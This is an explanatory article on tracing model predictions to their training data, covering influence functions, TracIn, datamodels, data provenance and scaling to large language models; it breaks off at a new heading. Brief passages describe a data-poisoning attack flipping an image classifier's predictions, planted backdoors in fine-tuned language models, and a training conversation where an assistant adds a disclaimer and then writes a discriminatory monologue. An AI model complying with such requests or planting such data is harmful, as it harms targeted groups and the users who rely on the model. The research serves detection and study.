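# Explaining Model Predictions by Tracing Them to Their Training Data

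## What does it mean to explain a prediction by its training data?

Training data attribution methods explain a machine learning model's output by pointing to the data the model learned from. They take one output, such as a credit score or a generated sentence, and score each training item by how much it contributed. Data provenance, a subject from database research, covers where those items came from and what people and programs did to them before training. Using both, someone can trace a single prediction back to the raw records behind it.

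One example is a loan application to a simulated lender, which Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2020) built with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, and described in *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance*. The lender's model estimates the probability that a borrower will fail to repay. The software refuses the loan if the estimate is above 50%, approves it at 20% or below, and refers the rest to a credit officer. Fictitious application 48 came from a plant operator in Arizona who reported an income of $90,000 and wanted $35,000 over 60 months to consolidate debts. The model estimated a 35.4% probability of failure. The software recommended approval, but the officer, who was also simulated, refused the loan. Although the officer made the final decision, the model's estimate had kept the application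 from being approved automatically. Explaining the prediction means explaining why the model estimated about 35% rather than, for example, 15%.

### From past loans to a number

A lender builds such a model from loans whose outcomes it already knows. Each past loan is a training example, a pair z = (x, y), where x holds the facts about the loan, called features (income, amount, credit history), and y records whether the borrower repaid. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ.

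Training means choosing those numbers. A loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the formula did on one past loan. A common choice for yes-or-no outcomes is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. With that loss, an estimate of 35.4% costs 1.04 if the borrower defaulted and 0.44 if the borrower repaid. The training procedure looks for the parameters that make the average loss over all n past loans as small as it can:

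θ* = arg min over θ of (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

After that the lender can score new applications with θ* alone, but the parameters contain no record of which past loan changed which number. In a model with one weight per feature, a person could at least see from the weights that a larger loan raises the estimate. A large neural network can have billions of parameters, and reading them does not explain why application 48 got 35.4%. A model is called a black box if its internal workings do not show a person why it gave a particular output. Huynh and colleagues recorded every step around their model and still concede that the learning algorithm inside "remains a black-box".

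### Features or examples

The more familiar way to explain a black-box prediction is feature attribution, which scores the parts of the input. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) contains a typical example. A finance company refuses a $71,000 loan to an applicant who earns $3,069 a month. The explanation ranks credit history as the most important factor, followed by loan amount and income, with gender last. It also lists the applicant's credit history as good. Because the ranking shows only importance, the applicant can't tell from it whether credit history helped or hurt the application.

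SHAP and LIME are both feature attribution methods. SHAP gives each feature a share of the prediction by averaging how much the output changes when that feature is added to different subsets of the other features. LIME creates variations of the input being explained, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. The coefficients of that simple model are the feature scores.

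Both methods take the trained model as given. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) wanted to explain where the model came from. Its parameters derive from the training data, so an explanation can name training examples. For instance, the estimate for application 48 is as high as it is partly because particular earlier borrowers, with particular records, defaulted. Explanations by features and by training examples both address why the model made a prediction, but they serve different purposes. An applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again needs the features, while a lender who suspects that some old records list the wrong outcome needs the examples.

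*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that explaining a prediction by its input and explaining it by its training data use largely the same techniques, and differ only in what is tested. One can grey out a patch of an image or remove a training example, and in either case see how the prediction changes. The argument seems right as far as it goes, but removing a training example takes far more computation, because it means training a new model, while greying out a patch means running the existing model once more.

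### Leave-one-out retraining

That expensive operation is nevertheless the plain standard for what influence means. Koh and Liang state it as a counterfactual: how would the model's predictions change if this training example had not been there? Leave-one-out retraining settles the matter directly. Train on the full data, remove one example, train again, compare. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write it as

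Inf(z) = m(θ*(D)) − m(θ*(D without z))

where D is the training data, θ*(D) the parameters that training on D produces, and m whatever one has chosen to measure, such as the probability for application 48 or the loss on it. Suppose the lender deletes one past default, retrains, and gets 34.9% where it had 35.4%. The influence of that loan on this prediction is then half a percentage point, upward.

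Measuring the effect of removing each of n training examples by retraining takes n + 1 training runs, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls "typically computationally infeasible" for modern models. Most researchers therefore estimate the effect without retraining, commonly with influence functions, which use derivatives to approximate it.

Randomness in training is a second difficulty, for the definition as well as the computing budget. Training starts from random parameters and visits the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data can give different models. If the estimate for application 48 varies by a percentage point from run to run, a half-point difference in a single comparison can't be distinguished from that random variation. The usual remedy is to repeat both sides many times and compare averages, which *Better Training Data Attribution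 via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) calls the expected leave-one-out score. This takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on making attribution more efficient, trained GPT2-small, a small language model, on only 1,024 sequences and tested the removal of each of 50 sequences in turn. With 50 random starts for the full data and for each removal, this took 2,550 training runs. Doing the same for each of the 232,585 text blocks in the full corpus would take more than eleven million.

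Averaging also changes the number's meaning to the effect of a training example on the models this procedure tends to produce, whereas the lender used one particular model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the average itself can also hide an effect. In a small synthetic regression task, removing one data point shifted the mean prediction more than removing any other did. Removing its neighbour shifted the mean only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs. Which of the two points is "most influential" depends on whether the person asking cares about the typical prediction or how repeatable it is, and they have to decide that beforehand.

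### Resemblance is not influence

Finding the training examples most similar to an input does not show whether they affected the model's prediction. For example, application 48 might resemble eleven past loans, eight of which went bad, but the model might have given the same answer if it had been trained without those loans.

Koh and Liang compared influence with similarity for logistic regression, a simple classifier, trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Their formula for influence contains a similarity term, but it also gives more weight to training examples that the model fits badly, so outliers can dominate. Influence is also larger where the parameters can move without raising the loss on other examples much. As a result, some training images of a 7 were *harmful* to the prediction for a test image that was also a 7. They looked so unlike the test image that they made the model less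 inclined to call it a 7. A plain similarity score would count all the same-label images as helpful, because every pixel value is positive.

Language models show the same gap on a larger scale. *LoRIF* compared three ways of retrieving training examples for OLMo-3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. RepSim picks the examples whose internal representations are most similar to the query's. LoGRA and LoRIF estimate influence from gradients, the directions in which each example would push the parameters. Another language model rated the relevance of the top retrieved example from 1 to 5. To measure influence, the researchers trained OLMo-3-7B for one more step on the retrieved examples and recorded how much more probable the target answer became (the "tail-patch" score).

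| Method | Tail-patch score | Relevance of top example |
|---|---|---|
| LoRIF | 0.986 | 3.04 |
| LoGRA | 0.546 | 2.49 |
| RepSim | 0.144 | 2.83 |

The text RepSim found looked more relevant than LoGRA's but had about a quarter of the effect. The researchers suspect that the comparison somewhat favours gradient methods, because the test takes one extra gradient step and so favours examples with a strong gradient. The test also measures the effect of adding weight to an example, which is related to the effect of removing it but not a substitute for measuring that. Still, the methods rank differently on relevance and effect, which is enough to show that relevance cannot stand in for influence.

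Influential examples can be rather odd. Both gradient methods ranked the same training conversation first for many unrelated queries, including ones about the psychological effects of verbal abuse and a negligence case. In that conversation, a user asks for a discriminatory monologue under a fictional pretext, and the assistant reasons about the risks, adds a disclaimer and complies. A similarity search would not have found this conversation. One plausible reading, according to the researchers, is that the model learned from it to add a disclaimer and then comply, and reuses that habit on sensitive topics.

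*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) reports a case in which highly ranked examples were unrelated to the question's content and shared only surface cues with it, such as the word "confidence". *Under the Influence* (2026) studied factual knowledge in models trained on Wikipedia and found that 66% of the sentences ranked among the ten most influential for a fact mentioned only one entity relevant to it. The top-ranked sentences therefore often don't state the fact, and a reader can't tell from the list alone whether the model really relies on them or the estimate of their influence is poor.

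Similarity search can still be useful if its makers label it properly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents a language model that retrieves the training data closest to its output in the model's internal representation. The paper describes this as "similarity not causation" and makes no claim about retraining.

### Provenance, lineage and PROV

Once the lender has identified the influential loans, it may want to know whether those records are reliable, and for that it needs their history. *A survey on provenance* (Herschel, Diestelkämper and Ben Lahmar) defines provenance as any information that describes how an end product came to be. This can range from a paragraph on where a dataset came from to a record that follows each data item through each operation. Lineage is the part of provenance that links an item to the earlier items it derives from. For example,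 it links a table row to the application form and credit report it came from.

The common vocabulary comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that sets web standards. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes any history with three types of node. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a row. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility. Application 48 gives a graph with one of each:

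recommendation/48 → *wasGeneratedBy* → classify_loans/48 → *wasAssociatedWith* → machine/98…

The recommendation (with its 35.4%) is the entity, the classification run is the activity, and the computer that ran it for the lender is the agent. The arrows point back in time. The full graph in Huynh and colleagues continues to the applicant's features, then to the application form, the credit history and the credit score, each with the party that supplied it. Their software can use such a graph to show an applicant where the lender got its data, or whether a human took part in the decision.

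A provenance graph does not show which data affected a prediction. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never puts it on the canvas. The painting activity used that paint, but few people would say that the painting derives from it. The standard therefore treats a chain of use and production as necessary but not sufficient for derivation. Huynh and colleagues face the same limit with their loan data. They can show that a piece of data went into the pipeline, which they call "syntactic usage", but not that it affected the outcome. The problem is greater in training, because the training activity uses *every* row. A complete and accurate record will link the model to each past loan in the same way, whether or not deleting that loan would change the estimate for application 48.

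### Joining the two steps

Influence can single out rows but has no access to their past, and provenance has the reverse problem. Missier, Torlone and colleagues (2025), in *From XAI to XEE*, propose to chain them. Let h be the trained model and x the input. A function I takes the prediction h(x) and returns the influential training examples. A function prov takes one training example d and returns its provenance graph. The end-to-end explanation is

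XEE_h(x) = { prov(d) : d ∈ I(h(x)) }

or in words, the set of histories of all the training examples that influenced this prediction. (The notation is a little loose. Two applicants may both get 35.4% for quite different reasons, so I must have access to x and to the training data as well as to the output value.)

The chain works only if the first function returns training examples, because prov can only trace items whose history was recorded during data preparation. Missier and colleagues rule out SHAP as the first step because it returns a ranking of the input's attributes. One could look up where the applicant's income figure came from, but that would give the history of the application and would not lead to the past loans.

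A lender that computes I(h(x)) learns which past loans moved the estimate, provided that the method approximates retraining well enough. It does not learn why those loans have that effect, or whether their contents are true. Missier and colleagues can only speculate about the reason in their own demonstration on Titanic passenger records, where they suggest that the top-ranked passengers may resemble the one in question in age or sex. The lender learns from the second step, prov(d), where a record came from and which operations altered it. If the recorded history is incomplete, this answer will be too, and even a perfect answer does not establish that any particular alteration had an effect.

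Suppose one influential loan had no income on file, and a preparation script filled the gap with the median income of all borrowers. The lender needed both the influence result and the row's history to find this value, which it can now check. But leave-one-out retraining tested the removal of the whole row, and the filled-in income may have had little to do with the row's influence. To find out, the lender would have to change that one value and retrain, a counterfactual that Koh and Liang also consider. Testing a different rule for filling gaps would be a bigger experiment, because it would change every row the script filled in this way.

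## How is the influence of one training example calculated?

Leave-one-out retraining removes a past loan from the data and trains the model again. Influence functions instead apply calculus to the finished model to find which way, and how fast, the parameters would move if that loan counted slightly less in training. One can then extrapolate from this small change to estimate the effect of removing the loan entirely. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s to find observations that distort a regression, mostly on very small datasets. For example, a 1980 paper by Cook and Weisberg used 24 observations and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang brought the technique to modern machine learning in 2017.

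### Reducing the weight of one example

Write R(θ) for the average loss over the n training examples, which θ* minimises. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε:

θ*(ε) = arg min over θ of R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At ε = 0, θ*(ε) is the original model. Each example has a weight of 1/n in R, so setting ε = −1/n removes z, and θ*(−1/n) is the model that leave-one-out retraining would produce. The aim is to find how fast θ*(ε) changes with ε at ε = 0.

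Koh and Liang's four-step derivation uses the gradient and the Hessian. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss on z changes as that parameter increases. The Hessian H is a square table of the second derivatives of R at θ*. It describes curvature, which is how steeply the average loss climbs as the parameters move away from the minimum in each direction.

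1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the new parameters satisfy ∇R(θ*(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0.
2. Let Δ = θ*(ε) − θ* be the change in the parameters. If Δ is small, each gradient is roughly its old value plus its curvature times Δ, which gives [∇R(θ*) + ε∇L(z, θ*)] + [H + ε∇²L(z, θ*)]Δ ≈ 0.
3. The original model was at a minimum, so ∇R(θ*) = 0. The term ε∇²L(z, θ*)Δ multiplies two small quantities and can go. What remains is ε∇L(z, θ*) + HΔ ≈ 0.
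4. Solving for Δ gives Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*), where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H.

The rate of change of the parameters at ε = 0 is therefore −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*). The gradient is like a push that z gives the parameters, and H⁻¹ converts that push into a distance, which is longer in directions where the other examples resist little.

To get from the parameters to a prediction, take a test case z′ and apply the chain rule to its loss:

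dL(z′, θ*(ε))/dε at ε = 0 equals −∇L(z′, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The raised T means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the products, which gives a single number. To measure influence on the prediction itself, such as the 35.4% for application 48, one can replace the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of the prediction.

This expression describes giving z *more* weight. Removal means ε = −1/n, which flips the sign:

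loss on z′ without z, minus loss on z′ with z ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z′, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

If the number is positive, the loss would rise without z, so z was helpful. The earlier definition of Inf(z) subtracts in the opposite order, so there a helpful example has a negative influence on the loss. Published formulas also differ in sign. *Under the Influence* notes that its version has the opposite sign from Koh and Liang's, because they report the effect of adding weight to an example. Anyone comparing scores from two pieces of software should check the sign convention first.

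The formula can fail at steps 3 and 4. Step 3 relies on training having reached a minimum. Step 4 requires H to have an inverse, which, when θ* is a minimum, means that the loss must curve upward in every direction around it. If the loss is flat in some direction, the parameters can move that way without changing the loss, and the formula has no definite answer. Koh and Liang meet both conditions by assuming that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, which means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point.

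Step 2 assumes a small change in the loan's weight. Removing one of 100,000 loans changes its weight by 1/n, which is tiny but not infinitesimal. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes the estimate as two straight-line approximations, one for how the parameters change with the weight and another for how the measured output changes with the parameters.

Computing H⁻¹ is the most demanding step. A model with 7,840 parameters has a Hessian with about 61 million entries, and the time needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang avoid writing out the Hessian by using algorithms that need only the product of H with a list of numbers. Each product takes about as much computation as computing gradients. The algorithms solve directly for H⁻¹∇L(z′, θ*), once per test case. After that, each training example needs only its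 own gradient and one dot product (multiply matching entries, then add). Much larger models need further compression, which reduces accuracy.

### A line through three points

A regression small enough to do by hand shows how good the estimate is. The model is y = θx, the data are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), and the loss on each point is half the squared error, ½(y − θx)². The best fit is

θ* = Σxy / Σx² = 23/14 ≈ 1.643

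which predicts 3.286 at x = 2. How much of that prediction is due to the point (3, 6)?

The model predicts 4.929 for that point and misses by 15/14. The gradient of its loss is −3 × 15/14 = −45/14. The Hessian is the average of x², or 14/3. Removing the point should therefore change θ by about

(1/3) × (3/14) × (−45/14) = −45/196 ≈ −0.230

and the prediction at x = 2 by twice that, a fall of 0.459. Refitting the line to the other two points gives θ = 1 exactly, so the prediction really falls from 3.286 to 2, or by 1.286. The estimate has the right sign but finds only 36% of the effect.

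Lowering the point's weight w gradually from 1 to 0 shows why. The fitted slope is then θ(w) = (5 + 18w)/(5 + 9w), which changes at a rate of 0.23 per unit of weight near w = 1 and 1.8 near w = 0, almost eight times as fast. The influence function extends the rate at w = 1 in a straight line, so it leaves out the term that step 3 dropped. The three points have a total curvature of 14, of which (3, 6) supplies 9. Without that point, only 5 is left to hold θ in place, so the same push moves it 14/5 times as far.

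Statisticians call the share 9/14 the point's leverage, h. Dividing the estimate by 1 − h gives the exact answer, 0.459 ÷ (5/14) = 1.286. The same correction works for the other two points.

| Point removed | Leverage | Estimated change at x = 2 | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/14 | +0.092 | +0.099 |
| (2, 2) | 4/14 | +0.367 | +0.514 |
| (3, 6) | 9/14 | −0.459 | −1.286 |

The first-order estimate is nearly right for the most ordinary point and worst for the most unusual one, which is a problem because people are often looking for unusual points. Here the estimate still ranks the three points correctly, but it makes (3, 6) appear only 1.25 times as influential as (2, 2), when the true ratio is 2.5. In the lender's data, the equivalent of (3, 6) would be a defaulted loan to someone whose income was far above everyone else's.

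To be influential, a point needs both high leverage, which comes from an unusual position, and an outcome that the model fails to fit. Leverage depends only on x, so a third point at (3, 3) would also have a leverage of 9/14. But removing it would not change the fitted line, because (3, 3) lies on the line that the other two points already define.

The correction is exact here because squared error has the same curvature everywhere. For other losses it is an approximation, though often a good one. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, applied it to logistic regression on image, email and audio data, removing 0.1% to 5% of the training examples at a time and refitting. The ordinary estimates were usually too small, while the rescaled ones were close to the true effects. The gap was large when the model had many parameters relative to the amount of data, as in a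 dog-or-fish task with 2,048 features and 1,800 images. The gap closed when there was far more data than parameters, or when a strong penalty kept the parameters small.

When a car image mislabelled as a truck was added to a training set, the ordinary, unscaled estimate understated how much removing it would change the model's output for that image. Someone using this estimate to screen for planted examples could therefore miss the most damaging ones.

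In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), Rubinstein and Hopkins derived how the error scales for logistic regression with d randomly distributed features and n examples, where d is well below √n. When one example is removed, the typical error of the ordinary estimate scales as d^1.5/n², ignoring logarithmic factors. An estimate that recomputes the curvature without that example has an error of only d/n². Both errors shrink quickly as examples are added, but the ordinary estimate's error grows faster as features are added.

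### What Koh and Liang tested

Koh and Liang first checked their estimates against real retraining. They trained logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits and chose a test image that the model got wrong. They then took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. A faster version of the calculation, which sampled training images at random, was also accurate. The conditions for this test were favourable, with a convex loss, a proper minimum and seven times as many training examples as parameters.

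They then deliberately broke the assumptions by testing a small convolutional network (a type of neural network for images) with 2,616 parameters. After 500,000 training steps, it had still not reached a minimum, and its loss did not curve upward in every direction. They added 0.01 to each diagonal entry of the Hessian so that it had a usable inverse, a fix known as damping. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

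They also tried a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner where no derivative exists. The plain formula greatly overestimated influence. When they calculated influence with a smoothed version of the loss, the correlation between their estimates and the results of retraining rose to 0.95.

To save time, Koh and Liang obtained the 0.86 by removing an image and training for 30,000 more steps from the already trained parameters, rather than retraining the network from scratch. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) explain why this matters in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* A neural network's loss has many minima, and retraining from scratch may end in a different one, whereas the formula only covers the neighbourhood of the current one. Damping penalises leaving that neighbourhood. If the original training stopped early, part of the change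 after retraining comes from the extra training rather than from removing the image.

Bae and colleagues found that these three differences account for most of the mismatch between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining. For most of the networks they tested, the straight-line approximation and the inexact algebra contributed at least ten times less. They argue that the formula gives a good estimate of what happens under a different counterfactual, in which one starts from the trained model, reduces the weight of z, and adjusts the parameters while keeping the model's predictions close to what they were. This may be the more relevant counterfactual for a lender explaining the one model it actually used, but it is not what most people understand by "without this example".

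Koh and Liang also used the scores to compare two classifiers trained to tell dogs from fish on 900 images of each. One was Inception v3, a large image network, with only its top layer retrained. The other was a support vector machine that compares raw pixels. Both correctly labelled a test picture of a fish, but for different reasons. For the pixel-based model, training images had less influence the more their pixels differed from the test picture's, and nearby fish mostly helped while nearby dogs mostly hurt. Pixel distance mattered much less for Inception. Its two most helpful images shared the distinctive markings of a clownfish, and some of the other most helpful images were of dogs. Because the comparison used a single test picture, it illustrates what the method can reveal but does not establish how the two kinds of model generally behave.

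A hospital example is closer to the lender's situation. The model predicted which diabetic patients would return to hospital, using records of about 20,000 patients with 127 features each. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and 3 of those had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, which left 3 readmissions among 4 children, and the model began to misclassify children in the test set. The influence scores exposed the cause. For a wrongly classified child, the 4 remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The model's weights did not expose it, because 14 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. Koh and Liang knew the cause because they had created the fault, which makes this one of the clearest demonstrations that influence scores can explain an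 error.

The same mathematics can also estimate the effect of changing a training example. The estimated effect of replacing z with an altered version is the influence of the replacement minus the influence of the original. Koh and Liang used this to attack the dog-and-fish network. For each test image, they made tailored changes to training images, too slight for a person to notice, then retrained the top layer and checked whether the prediction flipped. Changing one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction for 57% of the 591 test images that the network had originally classified correctly. Changing two flipped 77%, and changing ten flipped all but one. A prediction can evidently depend on a handful of training images, and on details in them that a person would not see.

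One experiment tested a way to find mislabelled data, using 4,147 training emails labelled as spam or not. The researchers flipped the labels of a random 10%, about 415 emails, and simulated a reviewer who checks some of the emails and corrects any wrong labels. The reviewer checked emails in order of self-influence, the estimated effect of removing an email from training on the model's loss for that same email, starting with the highest. A mislabelled email tends to have high self-influence because the other emails push the model towards the correct label, and only the email itself supports the wrong one. Over 40 repetitions, this order repaired the data with fewer checks than picking emails at random or starting with those that had the highest training loss. Ranking by training loss was a reasonable baseline because it takes much less computation.

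### Following the training run with TracIn

Influence functions use only the finished model. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, look instead at how the model got there. Suppose training uses one example at a time. Each step on example z changes the parameters from θ to θ − η∇L(z, θ), where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. To a first approximation, the loss on the test case z′ falls during that step by

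η ∇L(z′, θ) · ∇L(z, θ)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that reduces the loss on z also reduces it on z′. The method's score, TracIn, is the sum of these reductions over every step that used z. Examples with positive scores are called proponents, and those with negative scores are called opponents. If the scores used exact changes in loss instead of the approximation, the scores of all training examples would add up to the total fall in the test loss during training.

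Nobody wants to replay a long training run for each explanation, so the practical version uses checkpoints, copies of the model saved along the way:

TracInCP(z, z′) = Σ over checkpoints i of ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(z′, θᵢ)

TracIn doesn't require inverting a Hessian or training the model to a minimum of the loss. Most training processes examples in batches, so TracIn divides the effect of each batch among its examples according to their gradients.

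On a small digit classifier, the first-order approximation had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss at each step. Using checkpoints instead of every step loses some information, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions. In Garima and colleagues' tests, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss has levelled off.

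TracIn measures how much the steps taken on z lowered the loss on z′ during this particular run. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, contrasts this with most other methods, which estimate the effect of changing the training set. TracIn keeps the training set fixed and tracks how the model changes during training. For example, if the lender's file contains the same default twice, deleting one copy may change almost nothing, so leave-one-out influence is close to zero for both. TracIn gives each copy credit for the steps it caused.

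TracIn and leave-one-out retraining can even disagree about whether an example helped. Suppose the model trains on the same three points in the order listed, starting from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.05. The new case to explain has x = 2 and a true value of 2, so the ideal slope is 1. In the first pass, the step on (3, 6) moves θ from 0.24 to 1.03. This lowers the loss on the new case by 1.15, more than the other two steps together, and makes (3, 6) the strongest proponent. In later passes, the same point keeps pulling θ above 1 and raises the loss. After four passes, its total TracIn score is −0.41. Leave-one-out retraining rates the point as harmful throughout, because the fit is perfect without it. A TracIn score therefore depends on how long training lasted and, in this exact form, on the order of the examples.

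Garima and colleagues tested TracIn mainly by searching for wrong labels. In CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, they changed 10% of the labels to the incorrect class to which a trained model gave the highest score. They then ranked the photographs by self-influence. The first 20% of TracIn's list contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and one other method. All three methods used only the network's last layer in this comparison, which was necessary for influence functions because of the Hessian. The experiment didn't test whether TracIn's scores predict what retraining would do.

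A related method attributes parts of the model itself to training examples. A network's final weights are its starting weights plus the sum of all the updates made in training. In *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process*, Pfahler and Morik (2022) store every update, which lets them split the signal at any layer into contributions from individual updates and the examples that produced them. Ordinary mixed batches gave unusable values, so they trained on batches drawn mostly from one class.

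TracIn leaves out the effect of each training step on later ones. A step on z changes the parameters, which changes the next gradient, and so on to the end of training. Unrolled differentiation includes these effects by applying the chain rule through every update. According to Mlodozeniec and colleagues, it tends to work better than influence functions in experiments but needs more computing resources. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate its result when training runs long enough, even if the loss isn't bowl-shaped. This gives the formula from the first part of this section some justification in neural networks, where its original derivation fails.

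### Datamodels: learning the effect from many retrainings

A third approach accepts the cost of retraining and treats the results as data. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, train many models on random subsets of the training set and record each model's output for one test case. Then they fit a linear formula that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset:

output ≈ b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

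Here sⱼ is 1 if example j was included and 0 if not, b is a constant, and the weight wⱼ is the estimated effect of including example j. The formula does not use the content of the examples. Ilyas and colleagues call it a datamodel, and each test case needs its own.

With tens of thousands of weights to estimate, ordinary least squares would fit noise. The weights were therefore estimated with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises their total size and sets many of them to zero, because a prediction was not expected to depend on every training example. A regression fitted to 10,000 trained models with a well-chosen penalty predicted better than one fitted to 300,000 without a penalty.

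For CIFAR-10, those 300,000 networks were trained on random halves of the training set. Each took 17 seconds on one graphics processor. A machine with eight processors could train about 40,000 a day, so training all of them would take a little over a week. The same networks are used for every test image, so the computation is shared across images. The predicted output was the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong class.

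The linear formula was surprisingly accurate. On new random halves of the training set, its predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the true margin, averaged over 100 networks per subset to reduce random variation. In a harder test, specific groups of 10 to 1,280 images, chosen by various methods, were removed from the full training set, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects was still 0.96. For a fifth of the 300 test images examined, removing fewer than 40 training images chosen using the weights was enough to make networks misclassify the test image on average. With the best of the less computationally demanding methods tested, which included influence functions and TracIn, more than 600 would have had to be removed.

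Like the averaged leave-one-out score, a datamodel describes a training procedure rather than a single trained network. Its weight for an example is roughly the average effect of including that example when a random half of the other examples is in the training set. This can differ from leave-one-out influence on the full data. If two loans are nearly identical, a random half will often contain only one of them, so each can receive a noticeable weight even though deleting either one from the full data would change little.

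*MathaMAGICal* (2026) describes how to calculate influence for the specific model that made a prediction, such as the 35.4%. The method fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data, so the output varies only with the weights given to the examples. If training is also smooth enough, one can compute the derivative through the whole run exactly. A lender that wants to use this method must have kept the random settings from the original run.

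## How accurate are influence estimates for large neural networks?

A lender can apply the influence function formula to a small credit model on an ordinary computer. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian alone would have 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries and fill about 98 exabytes at two bytes per entry. Koh and Liang avoided writing out the Hessian, but the formula also needs a gradient for each training example, with one entry per parameter. Each document's gradient would take up 14 gigabytes, and a million documents would require 14 petabytes. Training adds these gradients up over a batch and then discards them, so they are not available afterward. Researchers therefore have to shrink both the Hessian and the gradients, which usually makes the influence estimates less accurate.

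### Shrinking the curvature and the gradients

Most of a language model's parameters sit in linear layers, which multiply a list of inputs *a* by a table of weights. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the gradient for that table is every entry of *a* multiplied by every entry of *g*, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Software can store the two lists for each token instead of the full gradient table, without any approximation. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a text of 512 tokens takes 4.2 million numbers as lists and 16.8 million as a table. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that chooses the more efficient form for each layer and each operation.

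The curvature has to be approximated, and a method called K-FAC does this in two steps. It first ignores curvature between layers, which splits the Hessian into one block per layer. It then treats each block as the product of two small tables, one recording how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how its output gradients do. For the layer above, a full block would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the two tables have 34 million between them. Inverting both tables gives the inverse of the block. A refinement called EK-FAC keeps the directions that the tables define but remeasures the curvature along each one. Researchers first used EK-FAC to attribute the outputs of language models in 2023, and they still compare newer methods with it.

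Another 2023 method, TRAK, compresses each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. The compressed gradients are much shorter, but their dot products stay close to those of the original gradients on average. For GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, a compressed gradient typically has 2,048 entries. LoGRA avoids building the full gradient by compressing the lists *a* and *g* separately.

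Liu and colleagues timed EK-FAC with compressed gradients on four H200 graphics processors, using texts of 512 tokens. Their library scored 337 texts a second for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 84 for one with 7 billion and 5.6 for one with 110 billion. At 3 billion parameters, it scored 116 texts a second, while two other libraries that kept the curvature tables at full size scored about one. Part of that gap comes from other differences between the libraries. Even the compressed version is slow for the amount of data that large models learn from. A trillion tokens is about 2 billion such texts, which would take 11 years to score at the rate for the 110-billion-parameter model.

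### Scoring in a single pass

All of this work normally happens after training, in one or two extra passes over the data. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) instead saves compressed gradients as training computes them, and collects the statistics for K-FAC at the same time.

Nautiyal measured the training time added when fine-tuning (training an existing model further) with LoRA, a technique that adjusts only small added matrices. Traceprop added 2.6% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. The fastest configuration of LogIX, an existing library, added 10.7% and 27.0% for the same two models. Its default configuration, which makes a separate pass to measure curvature, added 148% for the smaller model.

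Accuracy was harder to establish. Traceprop matched LogIX on a very small language model, but retraining both large models hundreds of times would have taken too much compute. On a model with 160 million parameters, the retraining results were too noisy to tell any of the methods apart. Gradient attribution was also no better at finding planted backdoors or wrong labels than simpler measures, such as the size of an example's gradient.

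### Differentiating through the training run

K-FAC and TRAK simplify a formula that assumes training has reached a minimum. Unrolled differentiation needs no such assumption. Suppose training uses example z at step t and ends at step T. For plain gradient descent, leaving z out of that one step changes the loss on the test case z′ by roughly

η_t ∇L(z′, θ_T)ᵀ [(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1})] ∇L(z, θ_t)

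Here H is the Hessian at each step, η is the learning rate, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged. Each factor in the square brackets describes how one later step stretches or shrinks the original change. TracIn leaves these factors out.

MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom introduced in 2025, computes the derivative exactly by working backwards through the actual training updates. Extrapolating linearly from that derivative to estimate the effect of removing a whole example is still an approximation, as it was for the line through three points.

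### Training on the output instead

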